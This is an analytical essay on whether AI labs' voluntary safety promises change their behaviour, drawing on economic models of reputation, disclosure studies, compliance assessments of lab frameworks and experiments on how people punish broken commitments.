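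An honest mechanic will sometimes replace several engines in a row by chance, and each replacement makes him look more likely to be dishonest. In *Reputation in Markets*, a lecture for an MIT course on game theory, Wolitzky (2024) considers motorists who would stop hiring a mechanic after 100 engine replacements in a row. A mechanic who has done 99 has a strong reason to give the next car a tune-up even if it needs an engine, because one tune-up proves that he isn't dishonest. But the next motorist can work this out, and so won't hire him after 99 replacements. That gives him the same reason to do a needless tune-up after 98, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier car, back to the first. If the mechanic cares enough about future business, nobody ever hires him, even if dishonest mechanics are very rare.

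Suppose the right repair is worth 1 to the honest mechanic and the wrong repair −2, and motorists always hire a mechanic they know to be honest. When one more engine replacement would end his business, the right repair brings 1 now and nothing afterwards, while the wrong repair brings −2 now and 1 from every later car. If he values each job at 75% of the one before it, all the later jobs together are worth 3 today, so the two choices are equally good. A more patient mechanic would choose the wrong repair. In general, the cut-off is (*u* + *w*)/(2*u* + *w*), where *u* is the gain from a right repair and *w* the loss from a wrong one. If motorists don't always hire a mechanic they know to be honest, some may hire him occasionally, but the benefit to everyone still shrinks toward zero as he becomes more patient.

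Careless AI labs often miss their safety goals, but careful labs also miss some through bad luck, so reporting a miss can make a careful lab look careless. A careful lab that has already reported several misses therefore has a reason to call the next borderline case a success. Readers who expect this will give the lab little credit for its reported successes, including the real ones.

In many other models of reputation, people prove themselves by doing something useful. Wolitzky describes one by the economist Bengt Holmström in which a worker whose ability nobody knows works harder because good results raise future pay. Karnofsky's forcing function is similar. The honest mechanic, by contrast, can prove himself only by harming a customer. Whether a safety promise is more like the worker's case or the mechanic's depends largely on whether the lab finds it easier to improve its safeguards or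 its account of them.

Wolitzky also covers a model by Stephen Morris that is closer to a safety report because it concerns advice. A good adviser shares the client's aims, while a bad one wants the same action whatever the facts. If both care much more about being trusted next time than about the present decision, the good adviser avoids any recommendation that would look biased, so the client learns nothing from the first round of advice.

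*When is Reputation Bad?* (Ely, Fudenberg and Levine, 2008) sets out several conditions for the mechanic's predicament. Customers must be free to walk away and unable to observe his behavior perfectly. The predicament remains even if later motorists get accurate but imperfect news about whether past repairs worked. It can disappear if there is a high enough chance that he is the sort who always makes the right repair, whatever it does to his reputation. He can also escape it by paying his early customers enough to hire him anyway, until they learn that he is honest.

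These conditions fit AI labs only in part. Business customers can leave a lab, but the public can't opt out of the risks from its models, so the relationship would continue even if trust collapsed completely, unlike at the garage. A lab can also do something like paying its early customers by delaying a finished product, which is expensive and which a careless lab would be less willing to do. Ely and Välimäki found that the losses are avoidable when everyone involved has long-term aims. A regulator that expects to deal with a lab for years may learn something useful by giving a doubtful lab another chance, unlike a motorist who will never return to the same mechanic.

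### Companies that stop reporting

A company can limit the record it leaves by saying less. Lyon and Maxwell (2011), in *Greenwash*, modelled a company with two activities, each of which may help or harm the environment. The manager may or may not learn each result early. They can withhold a result but can't lie about it, because outsiders can check anything the company discloses. If the company reports one success and says nothing about its other activity, an activist investigates and may punish it for hiding a failure. The activist doesn't punish it for failing, or for reporting nothing at all.

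The manager faces a real choice only after learning of one success and one failure. With no threat of punishment, the company announces the success and hides the failure. As the expected punishment rises, fewer companies do this, and none do once the expected punishment exceeds the most they could gain. Some then report both results, but others report neither. Lyon and Maxwell warn that activists may cause these companies to "clam up".

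Whether a company stays silent depends on the chance *r* that an activity succeeds, which outsiders know, and the chance *θ* that the manager knows how it turned out. When the penalty is high, a company with a mixed record reports everything if *r* is below 1/(2 − *θ*) and nothing if *r* is above it. For example, if a company's activities succeed 80% of the time and its manager learns half of the results early, the cut-off is about 67% and the company stays silent. If the manager learns 90% of the results early, the cut-off rises to about 91% and the company reports both the success and the failure.

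A company with a good record gains little by announcing a success that everyone expected, and loses a lot by revealing a failure. Silence protects the company as long as outsiders think its manager might not know the results. Once they are confident that the manager knows, they take silence as bad news.

For AI, this means that the labs with the best reputations for safety may gain the most from silence, unless everyone knows that they test thoroughly. Unlike the activist in the model, critics of AI labs also punish the failures themselves, which makes silence even more attractive. But silence is harder for a lab that has promised to publish its results, as Google found with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

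### Lying, leniency, vagueness and not looking

"Concealment" can refer to very different conduct. One kind is lying, where a lab says something it knows is false, such as that a model passed a test it failed. Lying is risky because the people who ran the test know the truth and may have records to prove it. In his account of pressure at Anthropic, Karnofsky does not suggest that anyone lied.

Lenient judgement is harder to detect, and the people doing it may not notice. Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026 shows how much room there can be for it. The old policy had a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Most of Anthropic's tests for this were too easy for the model, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Five initially gave answers that did not rule the threshold out. Anthropic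 contacted those five and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that no participants believed the model met the threshold.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several problems with this survey. The lowest probability employees could choose was "<50%", so someone who thought the risk negligible and someone who put it at 49% would have given the same answer. One table described the abilities it covered as ones "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic also followed up selectively with employees whose answers implied more risk. METR had no reason to think these conversations put strong pressure on anyone, though it saw only summaries.

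METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model automating research was very low, but it relied on other evidence, including its own tests and the model's months in public use. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, likewise thought Anthropic was right to release the model but wrote that its system for making such decisions "has broken down". He added that every other developer's system was worse.

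The survey's known flaws mostly made the model look less capable, as lenient judgement would. They don't show that the promise caused the leniency, since a hurried company can write a poor survey for many reasons. The threshold was also lower than the two Karnofsky thought would be so damaging, so the pressure may have been weaker.

A company can avoid having to admit a failure later by wording its promise vaguely. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards before they were ready, the company would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", and it would judge for itself what was prompt and acceptable. Anthropic later considered defining its two highest sets of safeguards, ASL-4 and ASL-5, so loosely that it could easily comply, but rejected the idea because it would undermine the intent of the policy. Vagueness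 can also reflect honest uncertainty. Anthropic had left those levels largely undefined in 2023 because it did not yet know what such capable models would require.

A precise rule can fail in a related way. Karnofsky warns that when employees think a required protection is unreasonable, they may work hard to satisfy its wording while ignoring its purpose. The company can then accurately report that it complied.

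A lab can also avoid bad news by not looking for it. If it never tests for a dangerous ability, it can truthfully report that it has found no sign of one. In Lyon and Maxwell's model, companies have no incentive to adopt a system for measuring their environmental impact, because such a system makes it harder to claim ignorance when they have a failure to hide. The model leaves out the system's practical benefits, such as better internal control, and labs likewise have good reasons to know what their AI systems can do.

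In the disclosure example, suppose that not testing halves the chance of discovery to 15%, because the lab holds no incriminating results. Without a promise, the expected cost of not testing is then 15, less than the cost of 20 for admitting a failure. With a reporting promise, it is 24, still slightly less than the 25 for admitting one. A promise to publish results therefore needs to come with a promise to run the tests. METR's original proposal would have required rigorous testing even from a developer that used the escape clause.

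### If somebody else is likely to find out

The strength of the argument depends on how likely outsiders are to discover what a lab hides. With the outcome promise in the example, the lab becomes candid again once that chance passes 37.5%. At 40%, the lab's expected loss is 64 if it hides a failure and 60 if it admits one. Because the lab now expects to lose the full 60 from a failure, spending 10 on extra testing is also worthwhile, so the promise makes the lab more careful without making it less candid.

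A lab can face a substantial risk of exposure even if no single person or group is likely to reveal its failure. Suppose the chance of exposing the failure is 20% for an employee, 15% for an outside evaluator and 10% for a rival. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one of them exposes it is about 39%.

Research on companies' environmental claims suggests that outside scrutiny affects what they disclose. Researchers writing on an LSE blog (2016) analysed the disclosures of thousands of companies from 46 countries between 2005 and 2008. They found that scrutiny from civil society and other stakeholders was a key factor in whether companies disclosed selectively, publishing many minor environmental figures and leaving out the important ones. Lyon and Maxwell cite a study of oil companies after the *Exxon Valdez* spilled 11 million gallons of oil in 1989. On average,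 major companies, not only Exxon, doubled the space they gave to environmental issues in their annual reports. The longer coverage was not necessarily more candid about failures.

METR's review of the Opus 4.6 assessment shows an outside evaluator correcting a lab's account. Anthropic had reported that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold. METR considered this inaccurate because one of the five employees Anthropic contacted had never directly answered the question, and it expected Anthropic to correct the statement. METR knew about the missing answer only because Anthropic had disclosed it in correspondence, so the check depended on the lab's cooperation.

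Anthropic also kept a general right to veto publication of the review, though it redacted nothing. It let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so a veto would have been noticeable. METR wants future agreements to let the company redact sensitive details but not block a review.

Evaluators who depend on labs for access or future work may become lenient. In *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?*, Hubbard (2002) found that California drivers were 30% more likely to return to a vehicle emission inspection firm that had passed their car than to one that had failed it. Firms' overall failure rates also affected demand. Inspectors therefore had a business reason to pass cars, and a lab choosing among evaluators could create a similar incentive.

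Watchers are also better at exposing some kinds of concealment than others. An employee can leak a test result that contradicts a public statement, but has much less to report when a colleague interprets unclear evidence generously. If a promise was vague, there may be no breach to expose. Outsiders can test a released model themselves, as METR did with Opus 4.6, but they need the lab to give them access to a model it uses only internally.

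## The view that promises a lab can rewrite change little

Some critics doubt that a lab loses anything by breaking a promise, as both of the previous arguments assume. A lab writes its own safety framework, decides what the wording means, judges whether it has complied and can change the text if the answer is inconvenient. If a lab can drop a promise with almost no consequences, the promise gives it little reason either to be careful or to hide a failure.

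### Cheap talk

Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker gives up nothing by making it and isn't bound by it, and listeners can't check it. In the classic model, from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), someone who knows the facts sends a message to someone who must act on them. If the two want nearly the same thing, the message is fairly informative. As their aims diverge, it gets vaguer, until the listener learns nothing.

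Suppose 40 labs out of 100 are careful, and outsiders can't tell which. If promising has no downside and makes a lab look good, all 100 will promise, and a lab that has promised is still only 40% likely to be careful. If fear of being caught stopped half of the careless labs from promising, 70 labs would promise, and the likelihood that one of them is careful would rise to 57%.

An observer who learned nothing from a promise has nothing to take back when the lab fails, and so judges the failure as if the lab had never promised. Careless labs can foresee this, so they have no reason to stay quiet. (The argument leaves out anger. People may punish a broken promise because they dislike being misled, even if they only half believed it.)

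The freedom to revise weakens a promise in a second way, because the lab can choose whichever harms it less, breaking the promise or changing it. In the earlier example about effort, breaking the promise added 40 to the lab's loss from a failure, and high effort was worthwhile only if the promise added more than 15. Now suppose the lab can rewrite the promise when it sees a failure coming, and the resulting criticism adds only 10. Its total loss is then 21 with low effort and 22 with high effort, so it chooses low effort.

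Rewriting a promise helps only with failures that a lab can see coming. A lab can move a deadline it is about to miss, but rewriting a promise to protect its model weights won't help much once someone has stolen them.

### Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superhuman AI could wipe out humanity, takes the harder line. After Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, he wrote that he would probably feel betrayed if he had ever had the slightest faith in the policy. In another post, which Mowshowitz also quotes, he said that as far as he could recall, whenever AI companies promise to do something safe and expensive later, "they renege as soon as the bill comes due". He allowed one exception, Demis Hassabis, who turned down higher offers for DeepMind and sold it to Google, which had agreed to an ethics board. By Yudkowsky's account, Hassabis kept his side of the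 bargain but Google didn't.

Yudkowsky's claim is hard to test without deciding beforehand what counts as a large sacrifice. Anthropic did switch on its ASL-3 protections when its policy called for them, and OpenAI slowed its work on Astra in August 2026, months after he wrote. He could answer that neither step required much sacrifice, since OpenAI still released Astra within a month. But if every promise a lab keeps is judged afterward to have required little sacrifice, no record could count against him. He also made these remarks after the event, so they are weaker evidence of foresight than a dated public forecast would be.

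Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's promises did some good while they lasted. He credits the old policy with modestly strengthening safeguards, getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write frameworks, and giving lawmakers in California and New York an idea to put into law. Karnofsky treats the anger people would feel if Anthropic broke its promises as a reason to avoid hard commitments. Mowshowitz replies that the policy worked because the threat of that anger enforced it.

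Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic, having dropped its central commitment, now has only statements of intent, and that outsiders must decide whether they trust its leaders to choose well. He wants employees to say "intending" instead of "committed". He has considerable trust in Anthropic himself, and expects it to behave much better than its least careful rivals because he thinks its people will choose to. He also credits it with refusing to back down in a dispute with the US Department of War, and he puts more hope in a lab taking a stand today than in a promise to take one later. He says he will publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever makes a real sacrifice to pause for an extended period.

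Mowshowitz's reaction is a problem for the cheap-talk argument. He follows these policies as closely as almost anyone, and he thinks Anthropic was right to announce that it would not keep its commitment, but he still wants it to face consequences for breaking its word. So at least one well-informed observer judges the company more harshly because it made the promise.

### What a promise earns before anyone tests it

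A promise to stop at some future danger point can benefit a lab years before the danger arrives. In an exchange with Anthropic's staff that Mowshowitz reproduces, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher at Cambridge, said the company and its employees had presented its commitments as firmer than they were. He said they had used the commitments to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety, and argue for voluntary rules when governments had more appetite for strict ones. He thought it plausible that the commitments had also attracted investors but couldn't confirm it.

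Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, accepted much of this. He agreed that the policy had played some role in recruitment, though he thought talk of not advancing the frontier of AI capabilities had mattered more. He also said that many employees, himself included, had made the commitments sound more ironclad than they proved to be, and that this showed poor judgement. He declined to discuss fundraising.

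Thomas disagreed about regulation. He said the early commitments were meant to make strict laws more likely by showing that such rules worked in practice. They largely failed, partly because politics changed and partly because precise thresholds were very hard to write years in advance. He saw some benefit in learning this from a voluntary policy before a bad rule became law.

How firm the commitments sounded depended on who was talking. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy was a binding commitment. When a critic complained online that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, answered that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic evidently hadn't read it. Hubinger has since said he meant only that the policy stated clearly where the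 lines were, not that Anthropic would never move them.

The evidence about customers is weaker. One of the experts who graded labs for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) accused companies of promoting their products as safer than the alternatives when the differences are marginal for the largest risks. This opinion about marketing doesn't show that anyone bought a model because of a safety framework.

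If promises do win a lab staff and customers, breaking them carries some risk, because those people can leave. A missed chance to regulate is harder to recover, because a legislature that holds off when companies promise to behave may not have the votes to act two years later.

### Promises to the White House

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined how well the 16 companies that signed the White House commitments had kept them. Fifteen of the companies signed in 2023 and Apple signed in 2024. The researchers broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outside experts attack its models to find weaknesses. They used only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company on every question and agreed 76% of the time, and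 the whole team settled the disagreements.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), while Apple scored lowest (13%). The seven companies that signed the commitments in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45%. Both groups had had more than 15 months to meet them, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the July group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, those companies promised what they were already doing, which is roughly what a sceptic would expect.

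Scores on single questions point the same way. Every company described what its models can do, which is also good advertising. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public safety information with the government. On protecting model weights the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. (The paper also gives 23%, because its detailed table awards Palantir full marks where the text awards none.)

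A zero in this study means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish proof, and they have good reasons not to describe in detail how they guard model weights. High scores can also mislead, since the 92% average for labelling AI-generated audio and images includes the half of the companies that made no such models and passed automatically.

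The study also has no comparison group, so it can't show whether the signatories behaved differently from similar companies that didn't sign, or from how they would have behaved without signing.

### What twelve frameworks commit their authors to

Safety frameworks are more detailed than the White House commitments. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve of them from 0% to 100% on each criterion, with equal weight for identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. Several researchers checked the scores for consistency. The frameworks scored between 8% and 34%. A firm "we will" scored higher than "we may consider", so the scores partly measure how much freedom a company has kept for itself.

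The median score was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on each criterion would score 54%, so most of the companies could promise far more without inventing new practices. G42, an Emirati company, came third with 24%, ahead of Google DeepMind with 20%. SaferAI, the non-profit that ran the study, disclosed that it had helped G42 write its framework.

Independent checks were especially weak. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, and none promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews risks, but the company's leadership can make decisions without it.

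Two companies revised their frameworks during the study. Google DeepMind had set one threshold at AI that could, for example, double the 2020–2024 pace of AI progress, but replaced this with "substantially accelerating from historical rates", which is much harder to check. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber abilities, and the final framework, published in August, no longer contained them. xAI gave no clear justification for its changes, though it may have had a good reason, since draft thresholds can be badly chosen. Sceptics predict this sequence, in which a lab reaches a threshold and then removes it.

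### The review behind the July 2026 headlines

In July 2026 American public radio stations carried a story that leading AI companies had "quietly backed away" from some safety protocols, according to a third-party review. Texas Public Radio's version identifies the review as the AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. For this edition the institute gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, covering 37 indicators in six areas, and sent them a survey, which five returned. Seven outside experts then graded the companies, each deciding how much weight to give each indicator.

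Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C and Meta a D+. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The radio story drew on a finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally" if their models came close to specified dangers. One reviewer objected that under every developer's framework, strict rules stop applying if competitors don't follow similar ones.

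The Future of Life Institute also described a newer kind of pledge. Within days of each other, Anthropic and OpenAI said they endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development. Both pledges depended on several well-resourced companies in different countries, including China, stopping at the same time on terms everyone could verify. Neither pledge defined what would trigger a pause or who would decide. A lab gives up very little by making such a pledge, because its conditions may never hold.

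Anthropic announced its change, explained it at length and drew a lot of attention, so "quietly" doesn't describe all four companies, though other labs have changed frameworks without saying so. The grades also partly reflect what the institute values, since the indicators include answering its survey and endorsing a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action and that several panel members share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies that release their models' weights and leave customers to add their own controls.

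The finding about pause pledges depends less on the panel's leanings than the grades do, because anyone can compare the old and new texts.

| Company | White House commitments met, on public evidence to the end of 2024 | Score for safety framework | Overall grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
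| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | Not graded |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F |

Google's scores of 77% and 20% are compatible because they measure different things. Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps towards loosely worded promises, and the vaguer a promise is, the easier it is to score as kept. Stelling and colleagues instead held frameworks to the standards of older high-risk industries.

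### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

Some promises contain a number. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team, Superalignment, to work out how to control AI much more capable than people. It said that over the next four years it would use 20% of the computing power it had secured to date on this problem.

OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted less than a year. The company dissolved it in May 2024, when both of its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported later that month, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and never gave it anything close to the promised 20% of computing power.

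Even with a number, the promise was hard to check. OpenAI didn't say how much computing power it had secured, so nobody outside could work out what a fifth of it was. It also didn't say whether the team would get an equal share each year or most of it at the end. The promise covered only what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so if its computing power later grew tenfold, a fifth of the original amount would be 2% of the new total. And because OpenAI had promised the computing power to work on a problem, rather than to a particular team, it could in principle count other alignment work towards the promise until July 2027.

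The number did help people inside the company, because a team publicly promised a fifth can say that it got much less. It would be harder to say that a company fell short of the White House commitment to "empowering trust and safety teams". The best public evidence still comes from a departing employee and anonymous sources. It strongly suggests that OpenAI didn't deliver what most readers thought it had promised, but it doesn't settle whether OpenAI broke the promise as worded.

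### Unkept, unseen and unpunished

People often treat this record as a single finding that voluntary promises don't work. It contains several, and they need different evidence.

Labs have failed to keep some promises. Six companies that signed the Seoul commitments missed the deadline for publishing a framework. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework said it would share evaluation results.

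In far more cases, outsiders couldn't tell whether a lab had kept its promise. These include the eleven zeros for protecting model weights and much of the dispute over OpenAI's computing power. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies report and finds it difficult to separate poor transparency from poor practice. Counting all these cases as broken promises would overestimate how often labs break their word, and counting them all as kept would underestimate it.

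The White House commitments came with no penalty and no system for monitoring them, so a lab faced no official consequences for breaking one. It could still face other consequences. OpenAI lost a respected researcher who criticised it when leaving, and Anthropic had to defend itself against former defenders. None of the three assessments measured whether staff, customers or investors punished a company for falling short, so none of them can show that labs break promises without consequences.

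The cheap-talk argument depends on that last point and on the assumption that labs behave just as they would have without promising. The compliance record provides almost no evidence about that assumption.

### What a revisable promise can still do

A promise that a lab can change next year may still affect what it does this year. The main example is Karnofsky's account of Anthropic's safeguards against jailbreaks, since the company could revise the policy behind them at any time.

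Revising a policy can also take a long time. According to Thomas, Anthropic's staff could read early discussion of something like the February 2026 policy as early as January 2025. The old policy stayed in force for those 13 months or so, and the company switched on its ASL-3 protections during that time. Thomas maintains that Anthropic has always followed whatever policy was in force, and that people were wrong to read the commitments as permanent. Mowshowitz, less generously, says the requirements "got changed somewhat when inconvenient". Both could be right if small changes are quick and large ones are slow. A framework would then constrain a lab's general direction while leaving it some freedom over details, where many close decisions fall.

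A lab could answer much of the sceptics' complaint by letting outsiders check whether it keeps its promises. In September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a joint commitment with the White House. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a four-point plan focused on independent audits and internal controls. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that in early December the labs agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. Most safety promises have no deadline this close. In January anyone will be able to ask each company who its auditor is, but it will take longer to learn what the auditors may see, whether they can publish it, and whether a company can replace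 an auditor whose findings it dislikes.

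## Are failures judged more harshly after a promise?

The cheap-talk argument fails if onlookers punish a company more for breaking a safety promise than they would have for the same lapse without one. We can't observe how people would have judged Google in 2025 if it had never signed a commitment, but experiments can approximate that comparison. Researchers describe a failure by an invented company or politician and randomly choose which readers also learn about an earlier commitment.

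### The comparison that matters

In the ideal test, two randomly chosen groups from the same audience would read about the same failure, and only one group would know that the company had promised to avoid it. Any difference in their judgement would then come from the promise. Many researchers have made other comparisons, and the answers can differ a lot. Suppose people rate a lab's trustworthiness from 0 to 100 and give these invented scores:

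| | No failure | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| No promise | 50 | 40 |
| Promise | 60 | 35 |

The ideal test compares the scores of labs that failed after promising with those of labs that failed without promising, and finds a penalty of 5 points. Someone who looked only at labs that had promised would find a drop of 25 points after a failure. Any lab would have lost 10 of those points for the failure itself, another 10 are credit that the lab earned by promising and then lost, and the remaining 5 are the penalty.

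The penalty of 5 matters when a lab is deciding whether to promise, and the drop of 25 matters after it has promised. Compared with keeping quiet, a lab that promises gains 10 points if it succeeds and loses 5 if it fails, so with these scores promising is the better choice unless the lab expects to fail more than two-thirds of the time. Once it has promised, failing would lower its score by 25 points, compared with 10 for a lab that kept quiet, so the promise adds 15 points to its incentive to be careful. Some of this added incentive would remain even if the ideal test found no penalty. With a score of 40 in the bottom right corner, the lab that promised would still fall by 20, because it would also lose the credit its promise had earned.

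### The same act with and without the words

*Climate hypocrisy attacks are bipartisan, but their psychological impact is unequal* (Niella, Navajas and Deroy, 2025) reports two studies that come close to the ideal. Both were preregistered, meaning the researchers recorded their plans before collecting data, though they later adjusted some of the analyses. In the first study, 256 Americans judged ordinary people for everyday actions that harm the climate. For example, some read that Sofia had urged her coworkers to give up their cars for bikes and had then driven every day that month. Others read only that she lived in a city apartment and drove every day.

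In the second study, 706 Americans read made-up social media posts linking politicians to private jets, the fossil fuel industry or the meat industry. Readers rated the politicians' conduct less acceptable when the post added that the politicians preached green principles. The average rating fell from 3.49 to 2.83, or about half a standard deviation, a measure of how much ratings vary between readers.

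The penalty was weaker among people who supported climate policies, and when the politician was on the reader's own political side. If AI followed the same pattern, people who want labs to have safety policies would be the most forgiving when a lab broke one. Some of the angriest published reactions to Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026 seem to contradict this, since they came from people who care a great deal about AI safety. But those reactions may not be representative, because supporters who weren't bothered by the change had little reason to write about it.

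Readers also reported more anger, frustration and worry after reading about hypocrisy than after reading about harm alone. Hypocrisy made no detectable difference to how they divided $100 among three charities. Giving to an environmental charity doesn't punish a politician, though, so the charity result is weak evidence about whether people act on their disapproval.

Sofia never promised anything, either. She told other people how to live, and readers may have resented that as much as the inconsistency. Jordan, Sommers and colleagues (2017) argue in *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* that people dislike hypocrites for sending a false signal. Someone who condemns a bad act seems like a person who wouldn't commit it, and listeners who learn otherwise feel that the speaker won their good opinion dishonestly. This explanation would also cover promises.

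*We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes five studies. In the first, 619 participants read about offences such as an athlete taking drugs or a student cheating in a chemistry exam. They thought better of a character who condemned the offence, but only if they didn't know how that character behaved. In another study, participants thought worse of someone who downloaded music illegally after condemning it than of someone who did so after flatly denying it.

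Jordan and colleagues describe how a promise earns its 10 points in the invented scores, and why listeners might take back more than 10. A lab that publishes a safety framework is making a promise, but it is also condemning other developers to some degree, because stating the conditions under which a responsible developer would stop implies that developers who wouldn't stop are irresponsible.

### Broken word, bad policy or poor results

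Political scientists have run many experiments on audience costs, Fearon's penalty for backing down. In the survey experiments in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz 2007), participants read that one country had invaded its neighbour and that the United States had not used force. Those who also read that the president had threatened to intervene were about 16 percentage points more likely to disapprove than those who read that the president had stayed out from the start. The penalty was larger the further the president had escalated before backing down.

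When an experiment gives two groups the same outcome and varies only whether the president first threatened war, any difference in disapproval may not come from the broken commitment alone. Chaudoin (2012) explains in *Promises or Policies?* that a president who threatens war has done more than make a commitment. Doves may dislike the threat itself, and hawks may have wanted the attack, even if neither group cares about consistency. Kertzer and Brutger (2016) argue in *Decomposing Audience Costs* that audiences can punish a leader both for being inconsistent and for having threatened force at all.

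Chaudoin's own survey separated the effect of a promise from the effect of a policy more cleanly. Respondents read arguments for and against trade barriers, then judged a policymaker's decision about them. The argument against the barriers was randomly assigned, and in one version, the argument was that they would break an earlier international agreement. Learning this lowered approval mainly among people with no opinion on trade, while those who already supported or opposed free trade reacted much less. In a follow-up survey, the risk of foreign retaliation and a dislike of breaking the law both affected opinion more than inconsistency did.

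Chaudoin also cites a critique by Snyder and Borghard (2011), who favour the view that publics punish a leader for dropping a threat only if they supported what was threatened. Applied to AI, this would mean that people who never wanted a lab to pause won't punish it for breaking a promise to pause. Most people outside the industry probably have no settled view on whether a lab should finish a particular safeguard before a release, so news of a broken promise could sway them. Campaigners and investors are more likely to have made up their minds about the policy.

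*Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (Nomikos, 2019) describes research by Nomikos and Nicholas Sambanis that attributes most of the penalty for backing down to perceived incompetence. On this account, voters who see a leader back down conclude that the leader can't get the results they wanted or expected. Perceived incompetence accounted for a 28% drop in approval, far more than inconsistency did. The size of the penalty also depended on whether the researchers told respondents that the president's Pentagon advisers expected an intervention to succeed or to fail.

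Nomikos and Sambanis also found that Americans disapproved of foreign leaders who made empty threats, though less than they disapproved of American leaders who did so. The two researchers take this as evidence against the idea that voters punish empty threats to protect their own country's reputation. For AI labs, the finding is more useful as evidence that people can disapprove of inconsistency in leaders who don't represent them, since hardly anyone who judges a lab has a stake in its reputation.

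The finding about competence is harder to dismiss. When a safeguard fails, people will think less of the lab's ability whether or not it promised anything. A promise might lower their opinion further by raising expectations. A company that never mentioned safeguards against biological weapons may have chosen not to build any, whereas a company that promised them and failed either couldn't build them or didn't try hard enough.

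*Backing Out or Backing In* is the foreign policy experiment closest to the AI case because most safety promises are promises of restraint. Some respondents read about a president who threatened to fight and then didn't, and others read about a president who promised to stay out of a conflict and then joined it. The president lost support in both cases, but less for breaking the promise to stay out. Tomz's 16-point figure may therefore be too high for a lab that pledged restraint, even before accounting for the difference between a war and a software release.

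### What the company experiments compare

Business researchers usually measure perceived hypocrisy, the belief that a firm claims to be something it isn't. *Corporate hypocrisy* (Wagner, Lutz and Weitz, 2009), the source of that definition, varied the order in which people learned of a company's statement about social responsibility and of conduct that contradicted it. People thought the company more hypocritical when they read the statement first. Because everyone read a statement, the experiment is better evidence on when a company should make one than on whether it should.

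Wagner and colleagues measured perceived hypocrisy with a six-item questionnaire that later researchers have borrowed. Two of the items cover whether the firm keeps its promises and whether it says one thing and does another. A firm that promised nothing is unlikely to score badly on these, so perceived hypocrisy will tend to rise after a broken promise almost by definition. Lower trust in the firm, or less willingness to buy from it or work there, is better evidence of a penalty.

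Six experiments in the *Journal of Business Ethics* (2024) measured both hypocrisy and some of these consequences. In the sixth, 450 people, nearly all British, read about either Clorox, which makes household bleach, or Monsanto, the seed and pesticide company. Participants learned that a poll had rated the company's reputation as excellent (Clorox) or very poor (Monsanto). They then saw charts, supposedly from the company's own report, that showed its social performance improving over four years.

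A third of the participants read nothing more. Another third read that *Forbes* had listed the company among America's most irresponsible because it had spent over $3 million lobbying against new carbon laws. The rest read that it was listed because it had made no progress on its social goals. The bad news raised perceived hypocrisy by about 1.3 points on a seven-point scale for Clorox and by 0.5 to 0.6 for Monsanto. People who saw more hypocrisy were also angrier, and less willing to buy from the company, invest in it or work for it.

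But the comparison group had seen no bad news. In the invented scores, this comparison would measure the drop of 25, not the penalty of 5, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the company's claims from the effect of appearing on a list of the worst companies in America. Reputation also may not explain why Clorox lost more. Bleach differs from weedkiller and modified seeds in many ways that matter to the public, and people already thought worse of Monsanto, so its ratings had less room to fall.

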